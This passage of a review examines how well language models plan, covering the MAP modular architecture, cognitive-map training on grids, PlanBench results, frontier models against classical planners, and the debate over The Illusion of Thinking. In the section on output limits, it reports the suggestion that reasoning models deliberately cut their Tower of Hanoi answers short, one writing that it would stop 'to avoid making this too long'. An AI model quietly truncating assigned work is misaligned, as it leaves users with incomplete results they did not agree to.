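Mondal and colleagues tested MAP on a community graph from CogEval, the Tower of Hanoi, two kinds of puzzle from PlanBench and a set of multi-step reasoning questions. They compared it with GPT-4 given only the problem (zero-shot), given worked examples, or given examples with a chain of thought. They also included tree of thoughts, an earlier method in which a program searches among partial solutions that a model proposes and rates. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved without an invalid move.

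| Task | Zero-shot | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the highest reward | 54 | 91 | 91 | 55 | 100 |
| Four-step path | 20 | 42 | 47 | 50 | 95 |
| Detour | 54 | 38 | 69 | 33 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 54 | 36 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three numbers | 11 | 46 | 42 | 6 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four numbers | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 24 |

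MAP's perfect score on paths to the highest reward comes from only 13 problems, so its lead over GPT-4 with worked examples is about one problem. The result for four-step paths is much stronger, because MAP solved about twice as many problems as any other method. MAP also almost eliminated invented connections, with no invalid moves on three of the four graph tasks and 1 per cent on detours.

Reward revaluation is an awkward exception because psychologists use it to test flexible planning. MAP did slightly worse on it than GPT-4 given two worked examples, although the difference means little with 13 problems. Mondal and colleagues reported in the first version of the preprint that MAP significantly outperformed the two baselines on this task, but their later table does not support that.

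The PlanBench results are more modest. In Blocksworld, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, and the "Mystery" version replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. MAP solved 27.4 per cent of the Mystery problems, compared with 10.6 per cent for chain of thought and 0.2 per cent zero-shot. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, MAP solved 24 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-4 without the added modules. The first version of the preprint reported a wider gap on Logistics, 31 per cent against 10.5. For the later runs, Mondal and colleagues used a newer GPT-4 and added the TaskDecomposer. On a subset of 30 Logistics problems, evidently easier than the full set, MAP solved 53 per cent and tree of thoughts 10 per cent.

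The Tower of Hanoi with four numbers tests whether the method transfers to harder problems, because all the worked examples had three. MAP scored 24 per cent, which shows some transfer, and the other methods showed almost none. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the journal version, also claims "superior transfer across tasks" in its abstract. When Mondal and colleagues built MAP from Llama 3 70B, an open model smaller than GPT-4, it solved 50 per cent of the three-number problems, compared with 29 per cent for the same model with chain of thought.

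Only the Tower of Hanoi experiments used all six modules. For the graph tasks, the researchers left out the TaskDecomposer, and also the Predictor, because choosing a door already determines the next room. For paths of two to four steps, they dropped the tree search as well. The rise from 47 to 95 per cent on four-step paths therefore came from a much simpler system, which falls short of a working model of the prefrontal cortex. In that system, GPT-4 proposed one move at a time, a second copy checked the move against the list of doors, and the process stopped at the target.

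### Parts without coordination

Mondal and colleagues think MAP succeeds because it coordinates abilities GPT-4 already had. The clearest support comes from an ablation experiment, in which they removed one component at a time and reran the three-number puzzles.

| Version | Problems solved (%) | Invalid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MAP | 74 | 0 |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50 | 0 |
| Without the tree search | 32 | 0 |
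| Without the Monitor | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4 as the Actor often proposed illegal moves, and GPT-4 as the Monitor caught them. The rules were therefore available in the model, but the Actor did not reliably apply them. The components also depended heavily on each other. Without the Monitor or the search, MAP solved less than the 46 per cent that GPT-4 solved with two worked examples.

The explanation fits less well with the problems that MAP failed to solve. Mondal and colleagues examined one run in which it missed 6 of 24 puzzles. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. But in all six failures, the Actor at some point proposed no move that made progress, and the Evaluator at some point preferred a move that made no progress. In two of the six, the TaskDecomposer also set a bad subgoal. Coordination alone would not fix these errors, because the modules were faulty. GPT-4 was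 good at checking a rule and predicting one move, and noticeably worse at judging whether a state was closer to the goal.

The Evaluator's prompt may help explain why. The researchers prompted GPT-4 for a rule to estimate how many moves remained. The resulting rule added up how far each number was from its final position in the lists, with a penalty for being in the wrong list. GPT-4's output incorrectly stated that this never overestimates. If 0 and 1 are in place and 2 is alone in another list, one move finishes the puzzle, but the rule gives at least 3, because 2 has to go from the first position in its list to the third position in C, and the penalty is added to that distance.

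In five of the six failures, MAP returned to a state it had already visited. Such loops were one of the characteristic errors in CogEval, and the added controller did not eliminate them. The published algorithm lacks the list of visited states that a conventional search program would normally keep.

### The contribution of prompts and computation

MAP also had more help than the methods it beat. The TaskDecomposer's prompt explained goal recursion, a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi that psychologists sometimes teach to human participants. The Monitor's worked examples showed how to test a move by comparing a number's position with the length of its list. A person had to write such instructions for each new task.

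Mondal and colleagues also gave the strategy to the other methods to see how much it mattered. GPT-4's zero-shot score rose from 11 to 23 per cent and its score with chain of thought from 42 to 50, while its score with worked examples alone stayed at 46. The strategy therefore accounts for part of the gain, but MAP was still well ahead at 74 per cent. GPT-4 also did worse with five worked examples than with two.

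The examples mattered far more on Mystery Blocksworld. Removing them from every module cut MAP's score from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 0.2 per cent without examples and 7.8 per cent with them, so most of MAP's score on this puzzle depended on having both the modules and the examples.

MAP used much more computation than GPT-4 with chain of thought. For each three-number puzzle, the original MAP made about 149 calls to GPT-4, read 109,000 tokens and wrote 14,500, while GPT-4 with chain of thought made one call, read 1,300 tokens and wrote about 420. MAP read so much because every call repeated the rules and examples. Storing and reusing the answers to repeated prompts reduced its use to 42 calls, 47,000 tokens read and 2,800 written, and the score stayed about the same at 77 per cent. The puzzles were small. In the first version of the preprint, the shortest solutions to the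 puzzles MAP solved averaged 4.4 moves.

Using a lot of computation was not enough by itself. Tree of thoughts made 46 calls and wrote more than twice as many tokens as the version of MAP that used less computation, but solved only 6 per cent of the puzzles. Searching three moves ahead instead of two also made MAP use more computation without raising its score. However, tree of thoughts is a weak control because it did worse here than GPT-4 with no help at all. In a better control, GPT-4 would write roughly forty complete solutions with a chain of thought, and the Monitor would discard those with illegal moves. If that matched MAP, the cycle of subgoals and search would have added little beyond the checking.

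### What the brain analogy adds

Neuroscience gives some support to the proposed brain counterparts. The anterior cingulate cortex responds to errors and conflicts, and researchers think it then recruits the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to resolve them. The Monitor's feedback to the Actor imitates this interaction. The orbitofrontal cortex seems to represent the current state of a task and the value of possible outcomes, so Mondal and colleagues assign it both prediction and evaluation. They link the anterior prefrontal cortex to forming subgoals and pursuing them in order.

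But an engineer with no interest in the brain could have arrived at much the same design. In reinforcement learning, the Actor is a policy, the Predictor supplies the transitions, and the Evaluator estimates the value of a state. Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses subgoals, and game-playing programs routinely check that moves are legal. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that they took tree search and the division into subgoals from early AI research on problem solving.

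MAP's scores therefore do not test the analogy. One test would compare the brain-inspired division of labour with a different division that had equally detailed prompts and the same number of calls. Another would check whether MAP's intermediate results predict human errors or brain activity. In the first version of their paper, Mondal and colleagues left the comparison with neural data for future work. The analogy may well have helped them design MAP, which is a real but smaller contribution.

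MAP also has no counterpart of the hippocampus, although Momennejad and colleagues had called for one in the CogEval paper. MAP adds control over a layout that the prompt already supplies.

The first version of the paper named the prefrontal cortex in its title and called the system LLM-PFC. The revised preprint, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, removed the brain from the title and introduced the name MAP. The journal version calls the architecture "brain-inspired". The first abstract referred to specialised modules in the prefrontal cortex, while the journal abstract attributes planning to processes "predominantly associated with specific brain regions". The later wording is more cautious and better fits what the experiments tested.

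Every module in MAP is a transformer, yet Easterbrook and Momennejad present the work as a blueprint for architectures "beyond transformers" in a Microsoft Research talk also called *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. The results show that an ordinary program can get better plans out of transformers, but they give no reason to think that a planner must be built from anything else.

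### Writing out a map before choosing a route

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, tried to supply the map instead of the controller. They trained a language model to find routes through grids described in text by the coordinates of the start, goal and obstacles. Each grid had only one valid route. They trained the model on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 squares and tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20. A model that had only learned patterns typical of small grids should fail on the large ones.

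The models differed in what they learned to write before the route. One wrote nothing, another wrote a conventional chain of thought that traced the route backwards, and the rest wrote what Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map. For the square (0, 0), for example, the map shows that "up" leads to (0, 1), "right" leads to (1, 0), and the other two moves hit the edge. The model does the same for each square it reaches until it finds the goal, then retraces the successful path. Some models learned to mark dead ends, while others only listed the moves. The map could start from either end of the route, but starting from the goal worked better in most cases.

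In the harder test, the model had to write the entire shortest route at once. In the easier one, it moved through the grid over several turns, seeing its position and the available moves each time, and could take up to 200 steps to reach the goal by any route. The table gives the percentage of grids solved by models that worked back from the goal.

| Text before the route | Shortest route, written at once | Goal reached with feedback |
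|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 32.1 |
| Trace of the route | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| Map with dead ends marked | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Map without marks | 76.5 | 72.4 |

The difference is large, and it probably understates the advantage on unfamiliar sizes because the test set also included small grids. If all sizes were equally common, about a quarter of the grids would be within the training range, and these could account for most of the grids that the models without maps solved. Kim and colleagues also ranked the grids by complexity. The success of the models with maps declined gradually and was still above 40 per cent at level 25, although the training grids went no higher than 15. The success of the other models collapsed just beyond the training range.

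However, these models write out a search as well as a map. They record how the squares connect, go through them in a systematic order and then trace the route. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of representing the layout from the benefit of following a good search procedure.

Another comparison suggests that the search matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues trained a model to carry out depth-first search by moving through the grid, without first writing a map. It reached the goal in 94.5 per cent of the grids, compared with 88.5 per cent for the best model with a map. But it took many more steps, and the number grew roughly with the square of the length of the shortest route. The model that planned on a written map took paths close to the shortest.

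Prompting did not produce the same skill. Kim and colleagues showed Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 up to four examples in the map format. None of the models achieved meaningful results, and the researchers concluded that writing such maps requires special training. Yet o1 solved up to 38 per cent of the problems when the examples contained only the grids and their routes. It may have kept track of the grid in some other way, but OpenAI did not disclose its chain of thought. A model's failure to imitate one format is weak evidence that it cannot represent a layout at all.

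Kim and colleagues changed only the text the network learned to write, and added no module. This was enough for the network to plan on grids four times the area of any in training, which counts against the claim that language models need a separate planning component. But the experiment covers only one kind of problem, and the researchers worked out the search procedure in advance and included it in every training example.

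### What success with an added planner implies

People wrote the search into a program in MAP and into the training text in the grid experiment. Both additions made planning much better, but neither result shows that a language model cannot learn to plan without such help.

MAP's program mainly contributed the checks, a record of the current state and the order of the steps. A model could in principle put all three in its chain of thought, if it were trained to write them and to act on what it had written.

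*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes MAP as a template with six modules and reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as a template with one. Reasoning models have since done much better than MAP on Mystery Blocksworld without added modules, which suggests that dividing the work into modules helped GPT-4 but is not necessary for planning. The abstract of the journal version mentions comparisons with standard prompting methods and other agent systems, but none with a reasoning model.

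Practical systems still use planning modules, but *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a change in their role. Reasoning models now do part of the search themselves, while external programs increasingly enforce safety limits, preserve the state of a task and control which tools a model may use. These functions are also forms of control, but few of them supply the plan.

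Adding agents can still improve a recent model's plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, with and without a system of agents built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. On Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing length, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent with the agents. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-5-mini already solved most of the puzzles unaided, and the agents reduced its failures by about two-thirds.

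## Planning puzzles given to reasoning models

Puzzles with exact rules are a good test of whether a model can plan without an added planner, because a program can check every move and researchers can lengthen a problem or rename its parts. Reasoning models have attempted many such puzzles since September 2024, and their scores range from near-perfect to zero, partly because the tests demand different things. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. A model can fail at either. Some tests also gave models help, such as a program that ran their code or checked their answers.

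### Blocksworld and its disguises

PlanBench is a collection of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have developed since 2022. They took its problems from classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program receives an exact description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The best-known problem is Blocksworld. PlanBench's prompt for it, which *ARBOR* (2026) reprints, allows four actions: picking a block up from the table, lifting it off another block, putting it down on the table and stacking it on another block. The player can hold only one block at a time and take only blocks with nothing on top.

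The order of the actions matters even with three blocks. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A player who first gets A onto B has to take it off again, because B still has to go onto C. The shortest solution has six actions: lift C off A, put it on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

In Mystery Blocksworld, the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). The possible moves and their effects stay the same, but the verbal cues disappear (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). A model that has read many descriptions of people stacking blocks may produce a plausible plan from memory, but those descriptions are little help once the actions are renamed. A conventional planning program is unaffected because it treats every name as an arbitrary label.

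Misleading words could also interfere with a model's reasoning, much as the printed words do in the Stroop task. Some researchers therefore use meaningless labels. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for instance, replaces "stack" with "act3".

### OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

About a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported how o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did on 600 Blocksworld problems. Their paper was *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, where "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model". The problems had three to five blocks and took 2 to 16 steps to solve, and the models had to find the plans themselves. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

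| Version | Best earlier model | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6 | 56.6 | 97.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3 | 19.1 | 52.8 |
| Random strings as names | 0 | not tested | 37.3 |

Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the best earlier model on ordinary Blocksworld, solved less than 1 per cent of the Mystery problems from the same kind of prompt. Unfamiliar vocabulary was only part of the difficulty for this and similar models. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a translation of the Mystery terms back into ordinary Blocksworld, it still solved only 10 per cent.

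Valmeekam and colleagues added the version with random strings because the published Mystery words might have been in o1's training data. o1-preview did worse with the random strings, though they should have made the puzzle easier if misleading associations had been the main obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also changed from English to PDDL, a formal planning language.

On 110 longer problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6 per cent, even with the ordinary names. Most of its successes were on problems that needed fewer than 28 steps. If its risk of error at each step had been the same as on the short problems, where it scored 97.8 per cent, it should have solved more than 80 per cent of the long ones. Either larger problems were harder to plan, or the model did not reason for long enough. Valmeekam and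 colleagues noticed that its reasoning stopped getting longer once plans passed a certain length, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the early version.

They also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition to the goal that contradicted the others, such as requiring a block to be on two different blocks at once. A solver can detect such a contradiction without searching through moves. o1-preview called 27 per cent of these problems unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 per cent and gave a full but impossible plan for the other 54 per cent. With random names, it identified only 16 per cent as unsolvable and wrongly called 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems impossible. This was progress, since earlier models had almost never said that a problem was unsolvable, but o1-preview still often failed to check its answer against the goal.

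Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in every version in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per problem on ordinary Blocksworld and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a cheaper model may be the better choice when combined with a program that rejects invalid plans, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, reports that LLM-Modulo also improves o1's results and guarantees that any plan it returns is valid. The scores in the table are for o1-preview without a checker.

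### Newer models against planning programs

PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems are now so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from conventional planners. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 larger tasks modelled on the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks cover eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, elevator scheduling, parcel transport and Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some solutions exceed 1,000 steps. The current version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

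The models received each problem in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They had one attempt and no tools. A program checked their plans and accepted any valid one, regardless of length. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

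| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won the competition's 2023 track for plans of any length, and LAMA is a common baseline. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so the gap between it and GPT-5 suggests how much reasoning training contributes, although the two models probably differ in other ways. GPT-5 still depended noticeably on names and solved a quarter fewer tasks without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer.

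Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains, one about making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies and the other about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these domains, and the planner solved 53. In the other six domains combined, the planner solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. The planner ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

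A model might recognise a familiar puzzle despite the random names. Gemini's written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, parcel transport and a floor-painting domain from their structure, but never the other four. Recognition does not seem to explain its success, because after the renaming it solved 7 fewer tasks out of 104 in the four domains it recognised and 7 fewer out of 141 in the four it did not. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that, in a summary of Gemini's reasoning, the model treated a jumbled list of facts about blocks as a set of towers. The researchers suspected that it was relying on prior knowledge of Blocksworld, so they reformulated the problem.

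Long plans do not always require much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and built the required towers from there. This method always works with little looking ahead, so solving a puzzle with hundreds of blocks mostly demonstrates careful execution. Sokoban requires more foresight because a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

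These results still contradict the claim that a language model needs a separate planning module. No outside program searched for or corrected the plans, and the tasks were new. This conclusion applies only to finding a valid plan. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan, and they can guarantee that a plan is the shortest.

### The Tower of Hanoi in the clinic

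The Tower of Hanoi, which Mondal and colleagues used to test MAP, is also a classic test of planning in people. To move a tower of n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and put the smaller ones back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take at least 31 moves, and ten take at least 1,023.

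In 1982 Tim Shallice introduced a variant, the Tower of London, whose difficulty is easier to control. It has three coloured beads and three pegs of different heights that hold one, two and three beads. The participant must reproduce a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. Shallice found that patients with damage toward the front of the left hemisphere had particular difficulty, and psychologists have used both towers to assess planning after frontal damage.

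Even in patients, a low score can have more than one cause. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman argued in 1995 that patients with frontal lobe damage fail at the Tower of Hanoi mainly when they have to move a disk away from the peg where it belongs. The patients tended to make the tempting direct move instead. On this interpretation, they struggle to suppress a strong response but may still be able to look ahead.

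Clinical versions of the Tower of Hanoi usually have three to five disks. Tests of language models have used far more, and with more disks the puzzle increasingly measures whether a solver can repeat a simple rule without making a mistake.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known argument that reasoning models have a basic limit on planning puzzles. They gave models four puzzles and gradually increased each puzzle's size, n.

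| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

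Checkers can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but they cannot move backward. In River Crossing, an actor can be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. The models could not use tools, and a simulator checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from which R1 was trained. They analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size. At equal token budgets, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both scored zero on the hardest puzzles, though the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a higher difficulty.

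The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less, although they had most of their token budget left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales, but the drop in length could have other causes. For example, a model might have learned in training to give short answers to problems it rarely solves. Some later models also behave differently when a task becomes harder. When Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it wrote considerably more when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

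### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics first challenged the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi because some towers in the original experiments were so tall that the full list of moves could not fit in the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus according to its acknowledgements, estimates about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point for large towers and removed those with more than 12 disks from a later version of their paper.

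However, the collapse starts at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen estimates that the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models fail well before the token limit and suggests that they deliberately cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

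Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but the model may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the standard program is a textbook example. The program also doesn't show that the model could carry out the 32,767 moves itself.

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study counted every answer to it as a failure. The later version omits these sizes. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and that the first error came as early as move 4. Their reply is convincing about the collapse itself, because six people and a boat can be distributed between two banks in at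 most 128 ways, and an 11-move answer is too short for output limits to matter.

It is less clear why the models failed with three pairs. They may have searched badly or misapplied the safety rule. In one example with only two pairs, Claude identified a violation where there was none. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare online, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, familiarity may explain much of their success on the Tower of Hanoi.

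Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding just any solution, although the checker accepted longer ones too. The prompt in the later version asks only for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

### The ban on tools

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) object to the ban on tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that held three, and sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible". With access to Python, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Its first method was wrong, but it found the error using a simulation it had written and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but kept to a faulty method and gave an invalid solution.

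Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are well known, so calling one reveals little about a model's own reasoning. This objection applies to a model that retrieves a standard program, but not to o4-mini, which tested a method, found the fault and chose another. But Python kept track of who was on which bank and checked the rules, the tasks the model had failed at without it. Khan and colleagues therefore show what a model can do when it can run code, but their example does not undermine the finding that the same kind of model is unreliable without that ability.

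### Small errors in long solutions

A further objection is that Shojaee and colleagues mistook poor execution for poor planning. If a model makes each move correctly with constant probability p and cannot correct errors, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and 0.999¹⁰²³ is about 0.36, so a model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right would fail almost two times out of three.

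| Disks | Moves | 99% correct per move | 99.9% correct per move | 99.99% correct per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results, although the table shows that such a rate can make accuracy seem to collapse suddenly as puzzles gradually get longer. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight disks, its first error typically came around move 45. A constant rate that produced an error in half of all attempts by move 45 would also have spoiled about 38 per cent of the five-disk solutions. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, after getting past move 100 with ten. Its error rate must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle or on what it had already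 written.

A second experiment by Shojaee and colleagues suggests that the models failed at execution. The prompt included the standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to follow it, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. If the models had failed because they did not know a method, being given one should have helped. Results were similar for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm supplied there tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. Following it means carrying out a search, which may take far more steps than the solution itself, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models could follow a known plan.

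Sinha and colleagues isolated execution more cleanly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to work out the sums. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters got almost every first turn right, but it made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

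Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the earlier conversation, the further accuracy fell at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text treats a record full of errors as a pattern to continue. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

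Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could perform in a single answer. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could perform no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1 performed over 100. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list that each leading model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The limit was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

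Small gains in accuracy matter so much because of how errors accumulate. At a constant accuracy p, the number of steps that a model completes without error half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

This gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the Apple team mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They point out that in the Tower of Hanoi, the models followed the right procedure for many moves before going wrong. This argument is persuasive for the Tower of Hanoi, but it does not extend to River Crossing, where the models went wrong within a few moves. The addition task is also easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the position the previous move left.

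Even if a failure is only one of execution, it is relevant to the argument from the brain, because applying a known rule hundreds of times without drifting from it is close to what psychologists mean by cognitive control. But people also make mistakes in long, monotonous tasks, and Shojaee and colleagues tested no human participants. Without a score for people writing out the 255 moves by hand, the models' collapse at eight disks is weak evidence that they lack something people have.

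### A million moves by vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

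An ordinary program managed the calls. For every move, it requested at least three answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had become confused.

Voting works because independent errors rarely agree. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The probability that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is then

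P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a single vote (k = 1), there is almost no chance of completing a million moves. The chance is about 35 per cent with k = 2 and about 99.9 per cent with k = 3. The votes have to be on small steps, because if one call had to produce 1,000 moves at the same accuracy, only 37 per cent of the answers would be entirely correct, and the wrong ones would differ from one another in many ways. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole answers barely improved results on the addition task.

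In MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task, and the program carried the position from one call to the next. The model therefore had to execute a plan but not find one, although Meyerson and colleagues mention that models usually suggest the same strategy when asked. The model's error rate stayed about the same when the researchers added disks. This suggests that the rising error rate in the Apple experiments came from having to write one long answer, because a single Hanoi move is no harder with 20 disks than with five.

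### The 8-puzzle

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), also from November 2025, tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid with one empty square. The models did poorly, and the number of moves required cannot explain why. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, and a model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete 31 moves 97 per cent of the time.

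Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B, without code or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking had the best first-attempt score, 30 per cent, with a prompt that demonstrated a search method in which the solver prefers moves that reduce the tiles' total distance from their final squares. With ordinary worked examples, it solved 22 per cent. Gemini solved one puzzle under one of the three prompts, and Llama solved none. Both failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests that they lost track of the board.

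The researchers then gave models that failed up to three more attempts from the last valid position. In some trials, they also described the model's error and gave the length of the shortest solution. This helped some models with some prompts, though many of the successful runs were long and roundabout. In another test, the models chose one move at a time while a program updated the board for them, listed the legal moves and reminded them of their previous move. Even so, no model solved a puzzle within 50 moves. The models looped through the same positions or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

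This is good evidence of poor planning, but the one-move format probably makes the models look worse than they are. GPT-5-Thinking solved some puzzles when it wrote out the whole solution and none when it chose one move at a time. In the one-move format, each call received the board and the last move but no earlier plan, so a model that had found a good route had to find it again at the next call. Two calls could follow different routes and undo each other's progress. Scoring in the whole-solution format was also strict, because a run ended in failure if the board returned to an earlier position, even though the prompt accepted any valid solution.

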